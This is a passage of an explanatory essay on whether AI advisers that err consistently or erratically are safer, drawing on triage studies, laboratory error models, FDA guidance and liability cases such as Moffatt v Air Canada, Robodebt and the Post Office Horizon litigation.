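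People also need feedback on individual decisions, because an overall score can hide what they need to learn. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which 416 people judged an AI's answers, some of them with an AI assistant. Their overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, the share of mistakes they caught fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Better results when the AI was right hid this drop, so someone who saw only their overall score would have had no reason to overrule the AI more often.

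A user who knows when the advice is wrong still needs a better answer. Marvin's players could get one from a button that was never wrong. Knowing that one option is wrong is also enough when there are only two, but a doctor who distrusts a recommended chemotherapy has to choose another treatment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers tell users to double-check an AI's work but give them almost no means of doing so. They also warn that long use of automation weakens the skills that checking requires. If they are right, a user could learn when A is wrong while becoming less able to correct it.

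### A patient, a doctor and a lawyer

A patient with a headache would struggle to meet any of the three conditions. A's error region might be simple to describe in medical terms, such as "bleeds around the brain", but she doesn't know whether she has a bleed. She knows only her symptoms, which she may share with many people who got good advice. She also asks too few questions to gain much experience. Someone who asks a chatbot about her health once a month would need more than five years to ask the 66 questions in the earlier calculation.

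Feedback would often mislead her too. Most headaches go away, so advice to wait usually seems right, and advice to go to hospital can seem wrong even when it was a sensible precaution. Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, mixed up with other causes or missing altogether, and that people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The patient can't safely rely on feeling sure, either. In their experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

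A hospital doctor is much better placed. She could reach 66 cases within weeks, can see test results and scans, and may recognise that the errors cluster in one kind of patient. If A wrongly advises admission, tests may reveal the mistake within a day. But if it wrongly advises sending someone home, the patient may go to another hospital and the doctor may never find out. She would then learn to overrule A's mistaken admissions but not its mistaken discharges, which are more dangerous.

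A doctor's training sometimes lets her tell that advice is wrong before the outcome is known, but she won't necessarily act on that judgment. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately but were no harder to persuade. The students had only some knowledge of physics or logic, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors. But nurses in an experiment described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* were also swayed by an algorithm's recommendation.

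A junior doctor could even learn A's errors as facts. Vicente et al. (2025) warn that AI systems can pass systematic errors on to their users, perhaps especially those with less experience. An erratic adviser is less likely to teach the same error repeatedly.

A lawyer who asks for a precedent can look up the citation in a legal database before relying on it. This is better than the feedback in the Marvin game, where players learned whether a decision was right only after making it. If the case doesn't exist, one search exposes the error, whether the adviser would invent the case every time or only under some wordings. The lawyer can check every citation and doesn't need to know the error boundary.

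Other legal errors are harder to check. A cited case may exist but not support the argument, and the lawyer can discover this only by reading it. If the adviser always omits the same important precedent, the lawyer has no citation to look up. If it misjudges a client's chance of winning, the verdict may come a year later, or never if the parties settle. With that kind of advice, it is hard to learn when to overrule the adviser, and the lawyer's position is closer to the patient's than to that of Marvin's players.

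Predictable errors therefore help most in a fairly narrow range of situations, where checking every answer beforehand is too expensive but people find out the correct answers soon afterwards. For example, a doctor decides whom to send for an urgent scan and later sees everyone's final diagnosis. People don't need to learn the pattern of errors if they can check every answer quickly and reliably, and they can't learn it if nobody can check the answers even afterwards.

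### Telling people where the system fails

Users can be told where an adviser's error boundary lies instead of having to discover it themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people made better decisions with an AI after reading descriptions of how it performed on particular kinds of case, including where it was likely to fail. A clinic that had tested Adviser A against known answers could give its staff a list of the 16 faulty case types on their first day. Staff would then know the faulty types without having to work through 238 questions, and without patients being harmed while they learned.

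This shifts the work of learning from the user to an auditor, but users still have to be able to recognise the error region. A list that includes "bleeds around the brain" won't help the patient with the headache, while "headaches that reach full strength within seconds" might. Because an outdated list could be worse than none, the clinic would also have to repeat the audit after every update.

The content of the description matters as well. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant did, and others had read how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The experiment is small, but it suggests that explaining how a chatbot works does not replace telling people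 which of its answers to distrust.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a study of human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error. Until there is more, the choice between A and B depends partly on what the clinic can realistically tell its users. A's users need an accurate, current list of its failures, while B's users need one instruction, which is to ask again in different words and call a nurse if the answers disagree. Nobody has to know where B fails to follow that instruction, and it will still apply after an update moves B's errors, as long as they still vary with the wording.

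## How does medicine weigh bias against inconsistency?

Hospital laboratories have long faced a choice like the one between Advisers A and B. An analyser that measures blood sugar can read slightly high on every sample, or be right on average but give a different figure each time it measures the same blood. Many laboratories combine both errors into one number and compare it with a limit. This works for measurements on a scale, but triage is a choice between actions such as "go to hospital" and "wait", so it needs separate limits for missed emergencies and false alarms.

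### One limit for two faults

Laboratories used to judge bias and random error separately. Westgard and Westgard, in *Total Analytic Error*, trace this to analytical chemists, who usually measured a sample several times. Averaging the results reduced the random error and left bias as the main concern. A clinical laboratory usually measures a patient's sample only once, so the result contains both. In 1974, Westgard, Carey and Wold therefore proposed adding them together, in a formula that laboratories now usually write as

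TE = |bias| + 1.65 × CV

TE is the *total analytical error*, and |bias| is the size of the bias, whether high or low. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of repeated measurements as a percentage of their average. If the random errors follow a bell curve and the analyser reads high, about 95% of its results will be too high by less than TE. The laboratory compares TE with an *allowable total error*, the largest error a result can have and still be fit for a doctor to interpret.

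Suppose the allowable error is 8%. A biased analyser, with a bias of 6% and a CV of 1%, has a TE of 7.65%. A noisy one, with a bias of 1% and a CV of 5%, has a TE of 9.25%. Only the biased analyser passes. Other ways of scoring the same two machines give different winners:

| | Biased analyser | Noisy analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Total analytical error | 7.65% | 9.25% |
| Square root of (bias² + CV²) | 6.1% | 5.1% |
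| Results more than 8% from the true value | 2% | 12% |
| Results more than 5% from the true value | 84% | 33% |
| Healthy people with a "high" result, per 1,000 | 49 | 32 |

The second row is the square root of the mean squared error, the measure that *Noise* relies on. *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory* (Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues, 2017) reports that German laboratory guidelines combine bias and inconsistency in this way. A laboratory programme in Tehran, reviewed in *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance* (2026), uses both this formula and the one for TE. The two can give conflicting results because the square root describes the typical size of an error, while TE describes how large an error can get in all but the worst few per cent of results. The third and fourth rows show that, as with the drug doses earlier, the better machine also depends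 on how large an error must be to do harm.

An 8% limit on this formula is also a fairly low standard. Westgard and Westgard report that later papers replaced the multiplier with 4, 5 and then 6, which leaves a margin for an analyser that drifts between checks. With a multiplier of 4, the biased analyser scores 10% and the noisy one 21%, so both exceed the limit.

### Should a laboratory correct a bias or allow for it?

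The main objection to TE is that it lets a laboratory keep a known bias as long as the analyser is precise enough. *Proposal for the modification of the conventional model for establishing performance specifications* (Oosterhuis and Sandberg, 2015) points out that a laboratory can correct a known bias, and in many cases should if the bias is at least as large as the random error. If the biased analyser always reads 6% high, staff can recalibrate it.

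A rival approach, *measurement uncertainty*, builds this in. The laboratory first corrects any bias it knows about, then combines the remaining random error with its uncertainty about the correction:

combined uncertainty = √(uncertainty of the correction² + CV²)

Suppose the laboratory can estimate each analyser's bias with a standard uncertainty of 0.5%. After correction, 95% of the biased analyser's results should fall within about 2.2% of the true value (1.96 × √(0.5² + 1²)). For the noisy analyser, the figure is still 9.8%. The biased analyser was already better under the 8% limit, and after recalibration it is far better than the noisy one.

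The two approaches also differ on what a measurement is. Laboratories that use TE assume a true value and estimate how far a result might be from it. Supporters of measurement uncertainty reply that nobody can know the true value of a patient's sample, so a laboratory should report a range in which it believes the value lies. In practice, laboratories estimate TE with reference samples that already have an assigned value.

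Oosterhuis and colleagues, a task group of the European federation for laboratory medicine, concluded that total error (TE) and measurement uncertainty are complementary approaches. TE is familiar and simple, and suits checks that use a single control sample, because bias can't be separated from random error in a single result. The methods for setting limits on measurement uncertainty are less developed. But the group recommends that laboratories estimate and reduce bias and random error separately, since they have different causes and remedies. HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, has separate goals of 2% for bias and 3% for random error, as well as a combined limit of 6% for grading laboratories.

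The group also points out that if a hospital sends a patient's samples to whichever of several analysers is free, and each has its own fixed bias, the results will vary as if they came from one noisy machine. Similarly, a patient who consults several chatbots could get conflicting advice even if none of them ever changes its answer.

### When a measurement becomes a yes or no

Doctors often compare a measurement with a cut-off to make a yes-or-no judgement, and this changes how much each fault matters. Laboratories commonly set the upper limit of "normal" so that 2.5% of healthy people exceed it. Oosterhuis and Sandberg build on a model by Gowans and colleagues that allows analyser errors to raise that share to 4.6%, or 46 people per 1,000. If healthy people's true values have a CV of 20%, the biased analyser puts 49 per 1,000 above the limit and the noisy one 32. Only the noisy analyser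 passes this test, whereas only the biased one passed under the 8% limit.

This happens because the natural differences between people partly mask random error. The squares add, so a natural variation of 20% and a random error of 5% combine to only 20.6%. A bias of 6%, however, moves every healthy person's result closer to the cut-off. In Gowans's model, an analyser with no bias can have a random error of up to 0.6 times the natural variation, while one with no random error can have a bias of only 0.275 times that variation. An analyser that reads 6% low would raise fewer false alarms than a perfect one, but it would miss more sick people.

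Some laboratory methods also apply to AI advice. A clinic can test an AI adviser on cases with known answers, as a laboratory tests an analyser on reference samples. It can separately measure how often the adviser repeats the same error and how often its answer changes when the same case is repeated. The clinic should also judge the adviser by its performance in a single consultation, because many patients ask only once.

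The addition in the TE formula doesn't apply to advice such as "wait" or "hospital", because a clinic can't subtract a known bias from these recommendations or average them. The nearest equivalent of recalibration is to change the probability at which the system recommends hospital. If a developer lowers it from 50% to 20%, the system will catch more emergencies but also send more people to hospital who don't need to go. Correcting an analyser's bias doesn't involve this trade-off.

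### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A total error rate in triage counts missed emergencies and false alarms equally, although they do different harm. A missed emergency can kill the patient, while a false alarm mostly wastes time and money, though enough false alarms can fill an emergency department and delay other patients.

A clinic could instead weight each type of error and add them into one score. If a missed emergency counts as much as 20 false alarms, a system with five missed emergencies and 100 false alarms scores the same as one with no missed emergencies and 200 false alarms. The weights make the trade-off explicit, but they also let a system make up for missed emergencies by raising fewer false alarms. With a separate limit on each type of error, the clinic can reject the first system for its missed emergencies, and the second if the hospital can't handle 200 needless visits.

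Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found both errors in a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and gave the tool 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to care, such as a lack of insurance. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

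In cases with a single correct level, the tool chose too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%). It chose too high a level in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could stay at home (65%), though it sent none of them to the emergency department. Because these errors go in opposite directions, raising every recommendation by one level would catch the emergencies but give the healthier patients more unnecessary care.

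Overall accuracy was a misleading guide to the more dangerous error, which was rating emergencies too low. When the researchers added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, accuracy rose from 55% to 78%, mainly because false alarms for patients who could stay at home fell from 95% to 34%. The share of emergencies that the tool rated too low went from 47% to 56%. That increase could easily be chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

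The 52% figure comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool underrated the asthma in 28 of 32 answers, which is close to a consistent error. It underrated the ketoacidosis in 5 of the 16 versions that included test results and in none of the 16 without them, which looks more erratic. It made no such errors in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

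Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, challenge the figure for another reason. The original test made the tool answer with a letter and forbade it to ask questions. They put one version of each of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself, and varied the format:

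| Format | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter answer | 82% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, letter answer | 84% | 21% |

Between the first two formats, accuracy fell by only three points while the rate of underrated emergencies tripled. But every free-text answer in that 50% recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Whether same-day care is a dangerous mistake depends on how fast the patient is getting worse. Format had the opposite effect on a separate asthma case, which language models drafted under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 letter answers and in all 25 of its free-text answers. A limit on missed emergencies therefore means little unless it specifies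 the test format and what counts as a miss.

Cai, Bi and colleagues also measured inconsistency in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026). In August 2026, they gave six chatbots 50 cases, half of them emergencies, and asked each chatbot about each case three times in the same words. Overall, 89% of the answers matched the specialists' triage level. The share of cases given the same level all three times ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for the Chinese health chatbot Ant Afu.

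Four of the six chatbots never missed an emergency. Claude missed an emergency in 5 of its 75 answers (7%), but those five answers were spread over 3 of the 25 emergencies (12%). If Claude had answered each case the same way every time, the two percentages would be equal. An inconsistent system therefore needs a limit on the share of answers that miss an emergency and another on the share of emergencies it ever misses. Cai and colleagues also point out that sending everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies and be right in half of their cases.

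Their cases were tidy and had only three levels of urgency, which probably made the task easier. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients, and the best was right about 62% of the time. In primary care, the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) reports rates of 2% to 17% for advice that was not urgent enough and 8% to 29% for advice that was too urgent. No study in the review reported serious harm from the AI's triage. The 2% may be so low because the study that reported it used a stricter definition, which is another reason not to compare such rates directly.

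### Can a nurse catch the errors?

A hospital might accept a higher error rate if a clinician checks every recommendation, but the experiment with nurses mentioned earlier gives reason for caution. Its researchers describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some cases came without AI help. Others came with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

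The study measured how much more concerned participants were about emergencies than about other patients. They did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. If nurses without AI rated emergencies four points higher than other cases, the best predictions would widen that gap to more than six points. The worst would nearly close the gap or reverse it, leaving nurses slightly more concerned about the patients who were safe.

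The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. In principle each could have corrected the other, but the algorithm's misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those cases. Adding the highlighted data to the prediction made no significant difference. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong.

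These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the AI would help or harm on an average shift. Nearly all the participants were students, and the measure combines too little concern about emergencies with too much concern about other patients. The experiment also didn't compare stable errors with erratic ones.

### What US guidance expects of the clinician

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its view of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which sets out the four criteria that software must meet to qualify. The fourth is that the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

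To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what medical information it needs. They should explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and identify any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

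Software for urgent, critical decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. The FDA also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it says time pressure makes worse. A program that analyses patient records and raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device. So does software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. Device status keeps such software under FDA oversight but doesn't ban it, and the agency may choose not to enforce that oversight for lower-risk products.

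The 2026 guidance is more relaxed about software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide that only one option is appropriate. Consistently wrong software could present its answer as the only reasonable option, and the reviewing clinician would see no alternative that might prompt them to reconsider.

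In the nurse experiment, misleading predictions did harm even when the relevant patient data was highlighted, which casts some doubt on how much protection independent review provides. The experiment did not directly test the fourth criterion, because the FDA asks for much more than highlighted data, and software that warns of emergencies would probably still count as a device even if it met that criterion. A doctor choosing a long-term treatment has more time to compare a recommendation with the published guideline behind it. That comparison could expose a consistent error as easily as an erratic one, if the guideline is right and the doctor reads it.

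## How does the law treat systematic and arbitrary errors?

If the reviewing doctor also misses the error, an injured patient may sue. She has to prove what the AI adviser told her and, in many kinds of claim, that the developer or the clinic should have prevented the mistake. A systematic error is usually easier to prove, and it affects many people in the same way. An arbitrary error is harder to reproduce in court but awkward to defend, because the outcome depended on how the patient worded her question.

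### Proving what the chatbot said

In many common-law countries, a person who loses money by relying on a careless false statement can sue for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers (2024) applied this rule to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a decision of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused a refund.

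Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline suggested that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

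The case doesn't show which profile the chatbot had. The evidence was a screenshot of a single answer, so we can't tell whether other customers or differently worded questions got the same answer. The exchange also took place weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The decision also carries limited legal weight. The law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not specify how much testing would have been enough.

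The reasoning on reliance is still useful. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. By the same logic, a patient shouldn't have to ask a chatbot the same question again in different words. But if she asked Adviser B twice, got different answers and followed the one she preferred, the clinic could argue that her reliance was unreasonable. Adviser A's patients never see such a contradiction, so their reliance is easier to defend.

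A's patients would also find it easier to prove what advice they received. Suppose a patient kept no record of her conversation, and her expert witness puts her case to the adviser in ten wordings. If A makes a stable error on her type of case, all ten answers are "wait", and the court can be almost certain that she was told the same. If B gives the wrong answer to two of the ten, the test alone suggests only a 20% chance that B told her to wait. A civil claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, so B's patient would need the court to believe her testimony. A saved transcript would remove this difference, and so would a software update that made both errors impossible to reproduce.

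### When somebody knows about the error

A claim in negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm of a foreseeable kind. A developer who has never tested a type of case might argue that it could not have foreseen a systematic error in such cases. That argument gets much weaker after the first complaint, because an engineer can confirm the error with one run. The developer can then fix the error or warn every user, and will struggle to defend itself if it does neither.

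An engineer investigating a complaint about an erratic adviser may retype the patient's question, get the right answer and close the complaint. The developer could later say in good faith that it never found a fault. However, a developer that has measured a flip rate of 50% knows that some patients will get wrong answers, even if it can't say which ones. A claimant could argue that her injury was foreseeable from the day of that test. The developer's best reply is that negligence law requires reasonable care, and an adviser that is right 90% of the time may meet that standard.

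In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept using a method after warnings that it was wrong. From July 2015 to November 2019, it used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

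Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the average would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. For a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would be correct.

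Robodebt therefore fits the consistently wrong profile well, although it was a fixed formula and so could not be tested with paraphrased questions. It made the same mistake every time about people with uneven incomes, and it ignored a decisive fact, the timing of their earnings, unless they supplied it themselves. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

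A single error on that scale suited a class action because everyone's case raised the same legal question, whether the government could base a debt on averaging alone. The government admitted that it could not. The court still had to sort people into categories. About 254,000 of the 648,000 class members received no money from the 2021 settlement. The government had worked out the debts of about 202,000 of these people from other evidence, such as payslips, and had recovered nothing from the rest.

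Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought many claimants had good prospects with a claim for unjust enrichment, which would recover money the government had no right to keep. Negligence was a weaker claim, because he doubted that the government owed them a duty of care. The government had already agreed to refund what it had wrongly collected, and the settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

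A Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) describes how government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Tribunals later rejected the method in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which would have required them to show that officials exceeded their powers knowingly or with reckless indifference, and knew of or recklessly disregarded the likely harm.

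In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million. The misfeasance claim never went to trial, so the settlement doesn't establish that any official committed misfeasance. The new agreement also covered more people and more kinds of loss, so what officials knew doesn't explain the whole increase. But the case suggests how much a systematic error can cost when documents show that officials were warned. It also shows that winning individual appeals may not stop a systematic error if the organisation corrects each case but keeps the rule.

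### When the faults come and go

Horizon, the accounting software used in UK Post Office branches run by subpostmasters, is a less clear-cut example. It sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible, and 555 of them brought a group claim. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, examined whether the software could have caused the shortfalls. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that he found Horizon "not remotely robust" in its first decade and more robust later.

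Horizon fits neither profile exactly. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists 29 separate faults or groups of faults, at least five of which did not affect branch accounts. One appeared for about five months in 2010, while the effects of another lasted from 2000 to 2010. None of the faults had anything to do with wording, but to a subpostmaster they would have looked much like those of an erratic adviser, because the system usually worked and the fault might not recur when somebody investigated.

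The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, started from Horizon's overall reliability and worked back towards individual experiences. Fraser found that this approach did not allow a detailed analysis of single incidents. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, worked from the records of Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, and identified many specific faults. In 2006, a Fujitsu employee had written of one, "this bug has been around for years". If a clinic defended Adviser B by citing its 90% accuracy, its argument would have the same weakness as Worden's, because high average accuracy doesn't establish what happened to one patient.

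A dispute at the Lepton branch shows how better evidence can correct a mistake. The Post Office's management data indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. Fujitsu then checked the audit data, a complete record of what happened in the branch, including keystrokes, and it showed that he had not reversed the payment.

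The Post Office did not routinely consult this audit data in disputes, partly because Fujitsu held it and charged for requests above a yearly allowance. Fraser saw no sensible reason not to consult it when a subpostmaster contested a shortfall. The equivalent for an AI adviser would be a record of the patient's exact words, the answer, and the software's version and settings. Without that record, a patient who got one of B's wrong answers would be in a similar position to a subpostmaster without the audit data.

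Horizon also shows that intermittent errors can support a group claim. The court first tried questions about the contracts and the software, because these affected all the claimants, and left their individual claims for later. B's patients could share a trial about whether the system was reliable enough for triage, but each would still have to prove which answer she received. For A's patients, one test could settle both questions for everyone with the same type of case.

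### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can have to pay damages without proof that it was careless. US courts traditionally recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one pacemaker. A design defect affects every unit, and a failure to warn leaves users unaware of a danger. US courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product.

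A stable error looks like a design defect, since every user with that type of case gets it. Adviser B's sensitivity to wording is also part of its design, because every copy is identical and works as built. Comparing its erratic answers to manufacturing defects is therefore misleading, even though only some users get them.

In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to identify a reasonable alternative design. B's patients have an obvious candidate in majority voting over three wordings, which would raise B's accuracy from 90% to 94.8%. The developer might answer that voting costs more. A's patients couldn't point to voting, but they would have a stronger claim for failure to warn if the developer knew which 16 case types A gets wrong and didn't disclose them.

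Under the European Union's single test, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly covers software and will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker last updated in August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws and eight other countries as having published bills. The directive doesn't apply directly, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for its full benefits.

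Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume some of this in certain situations:

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
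| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions. Several should help victims of an erratic adviser, because their main difficulty is proving their case. Once a patient has made a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its logs and the results of paraphrase tests. B's contradictory answers to the same facts also look more like an "obvious malfunction" than A's consistent ones do. It is unclear whether courts will treat a single wrong recommendation, written in fluent and confident prose, as a malfunction at all.

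An earlier ruling may also help patients when errors are hard to reproduce. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The law is settled for those devices, and a patient could argue by analogy that B's overall test results show a defect, even if nobody can recreate her conversation. But the argument requires a normal failure rate for comparison, and if the court looks at overall error rates, A does worse than B (16% compared with 10%). The directive does not allow a court to find A defective merely because B is better.

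Developers can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Neither adviser's developer could easily use this defence, because an audit with an answer key can expose both kinds of error. The defence would suit a stable error that came from a mistake in the medical consensus, because every answer key would have contained the same mistake. Freeman and colleagues report that nine countries have kept the defence in their laws or bills, while Finland's bill leaves it out.

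Time limits may also protect the maker of a consistently wrong adviser. People have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A family that blames a death on the illness may never discover that bad advice contributed to it.

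The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial loss. A patient whose bleed went untreated could claim under it. A tenant who lost money through bad advice about an eviction, or somebody in Moffatt's position, would instead need a claim under national law, such as negligence or breach of contract.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI but later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

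### What "consistently" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on high-risk systems whether or not anyone has been harmed. Article 15, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

The words "in those respects" refer to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Read literally, the rule concerns whether these stay steady over time, not the flip rate. If A were right 84% of the time every month and B 90%, both would perform consistently in this sense, even though B contradicts itself. A system whose accuracy fell from 90% to 80% after an update would not perform consistently.

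Another part of the article comes closer to covering paraphrase. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. A regulator could reasonably apply that to answers that change with a patient's wording. The requirement also covers errors, so a developer couldn't comply by making B's answers consistently wrong.

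Article 15 sets no numerical limit for either fault. Developers must state their system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention flip rates, so B's developer might publish the 90% and leave out the 50%. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, which leaves the level open to dispute. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions.

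These duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot may fall outside both groups even if people ask it about their health, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose.

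Once the duties apply, patients could also rely on them in private claims. If a court accepts that Article 15 is a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, proof that a system breached it would create a presumption of defect under the product liability directive. The meaning of "consistently" would then matter to patients as well as regulators.

### Unequal treatment

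Discrimination claims depend on who the errors harm. In UK and EU law, indirect discrimination generally means applying the same rule or practice to everyone when it puts a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. These laws cover only certain activities and characteristics, and how they apply to chatbot advice is less clear.

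Adviser A could fail that test if its stable errors mostly concerned conditions that affect women, and B could fail it if its errors fell mainly on messages with the spelling mistakes of people writing in a second language, since these could be a proxy for ethnic origin. A claimant might use evidence like Gourabathina and colleagues' finding that extra spaces in a message led to more errors for women than for men. She would probably need tests on many matched messages because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

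If B's errors fall evenly across groups, a discrimination claim will probably fail, however arbitrary each error was. Creel and Hellman make a moral argument against arbitrary exclusion on a large scale, but private companies have no general legal duty to treat all customers alike.

Public authorities are more constrained, because courts commonly expect them to treat like cases alike, decide on relevant grounds and, in many situations, give reasons. The strictness of these duties varies by country and type of decision. Suppose a housing authority uses B to decide who gets emergency accommodation. Two tenants describe the same facts, one formally and one in slang, and only the first gets a room. The facts are identical, so they can't justify the difference, and a preference for formal English is not a relevant ground. The tenant who was refused has a strong complaint if she finds out about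 the other case. Her lawyer could also test B by entering her own facts in both styles.

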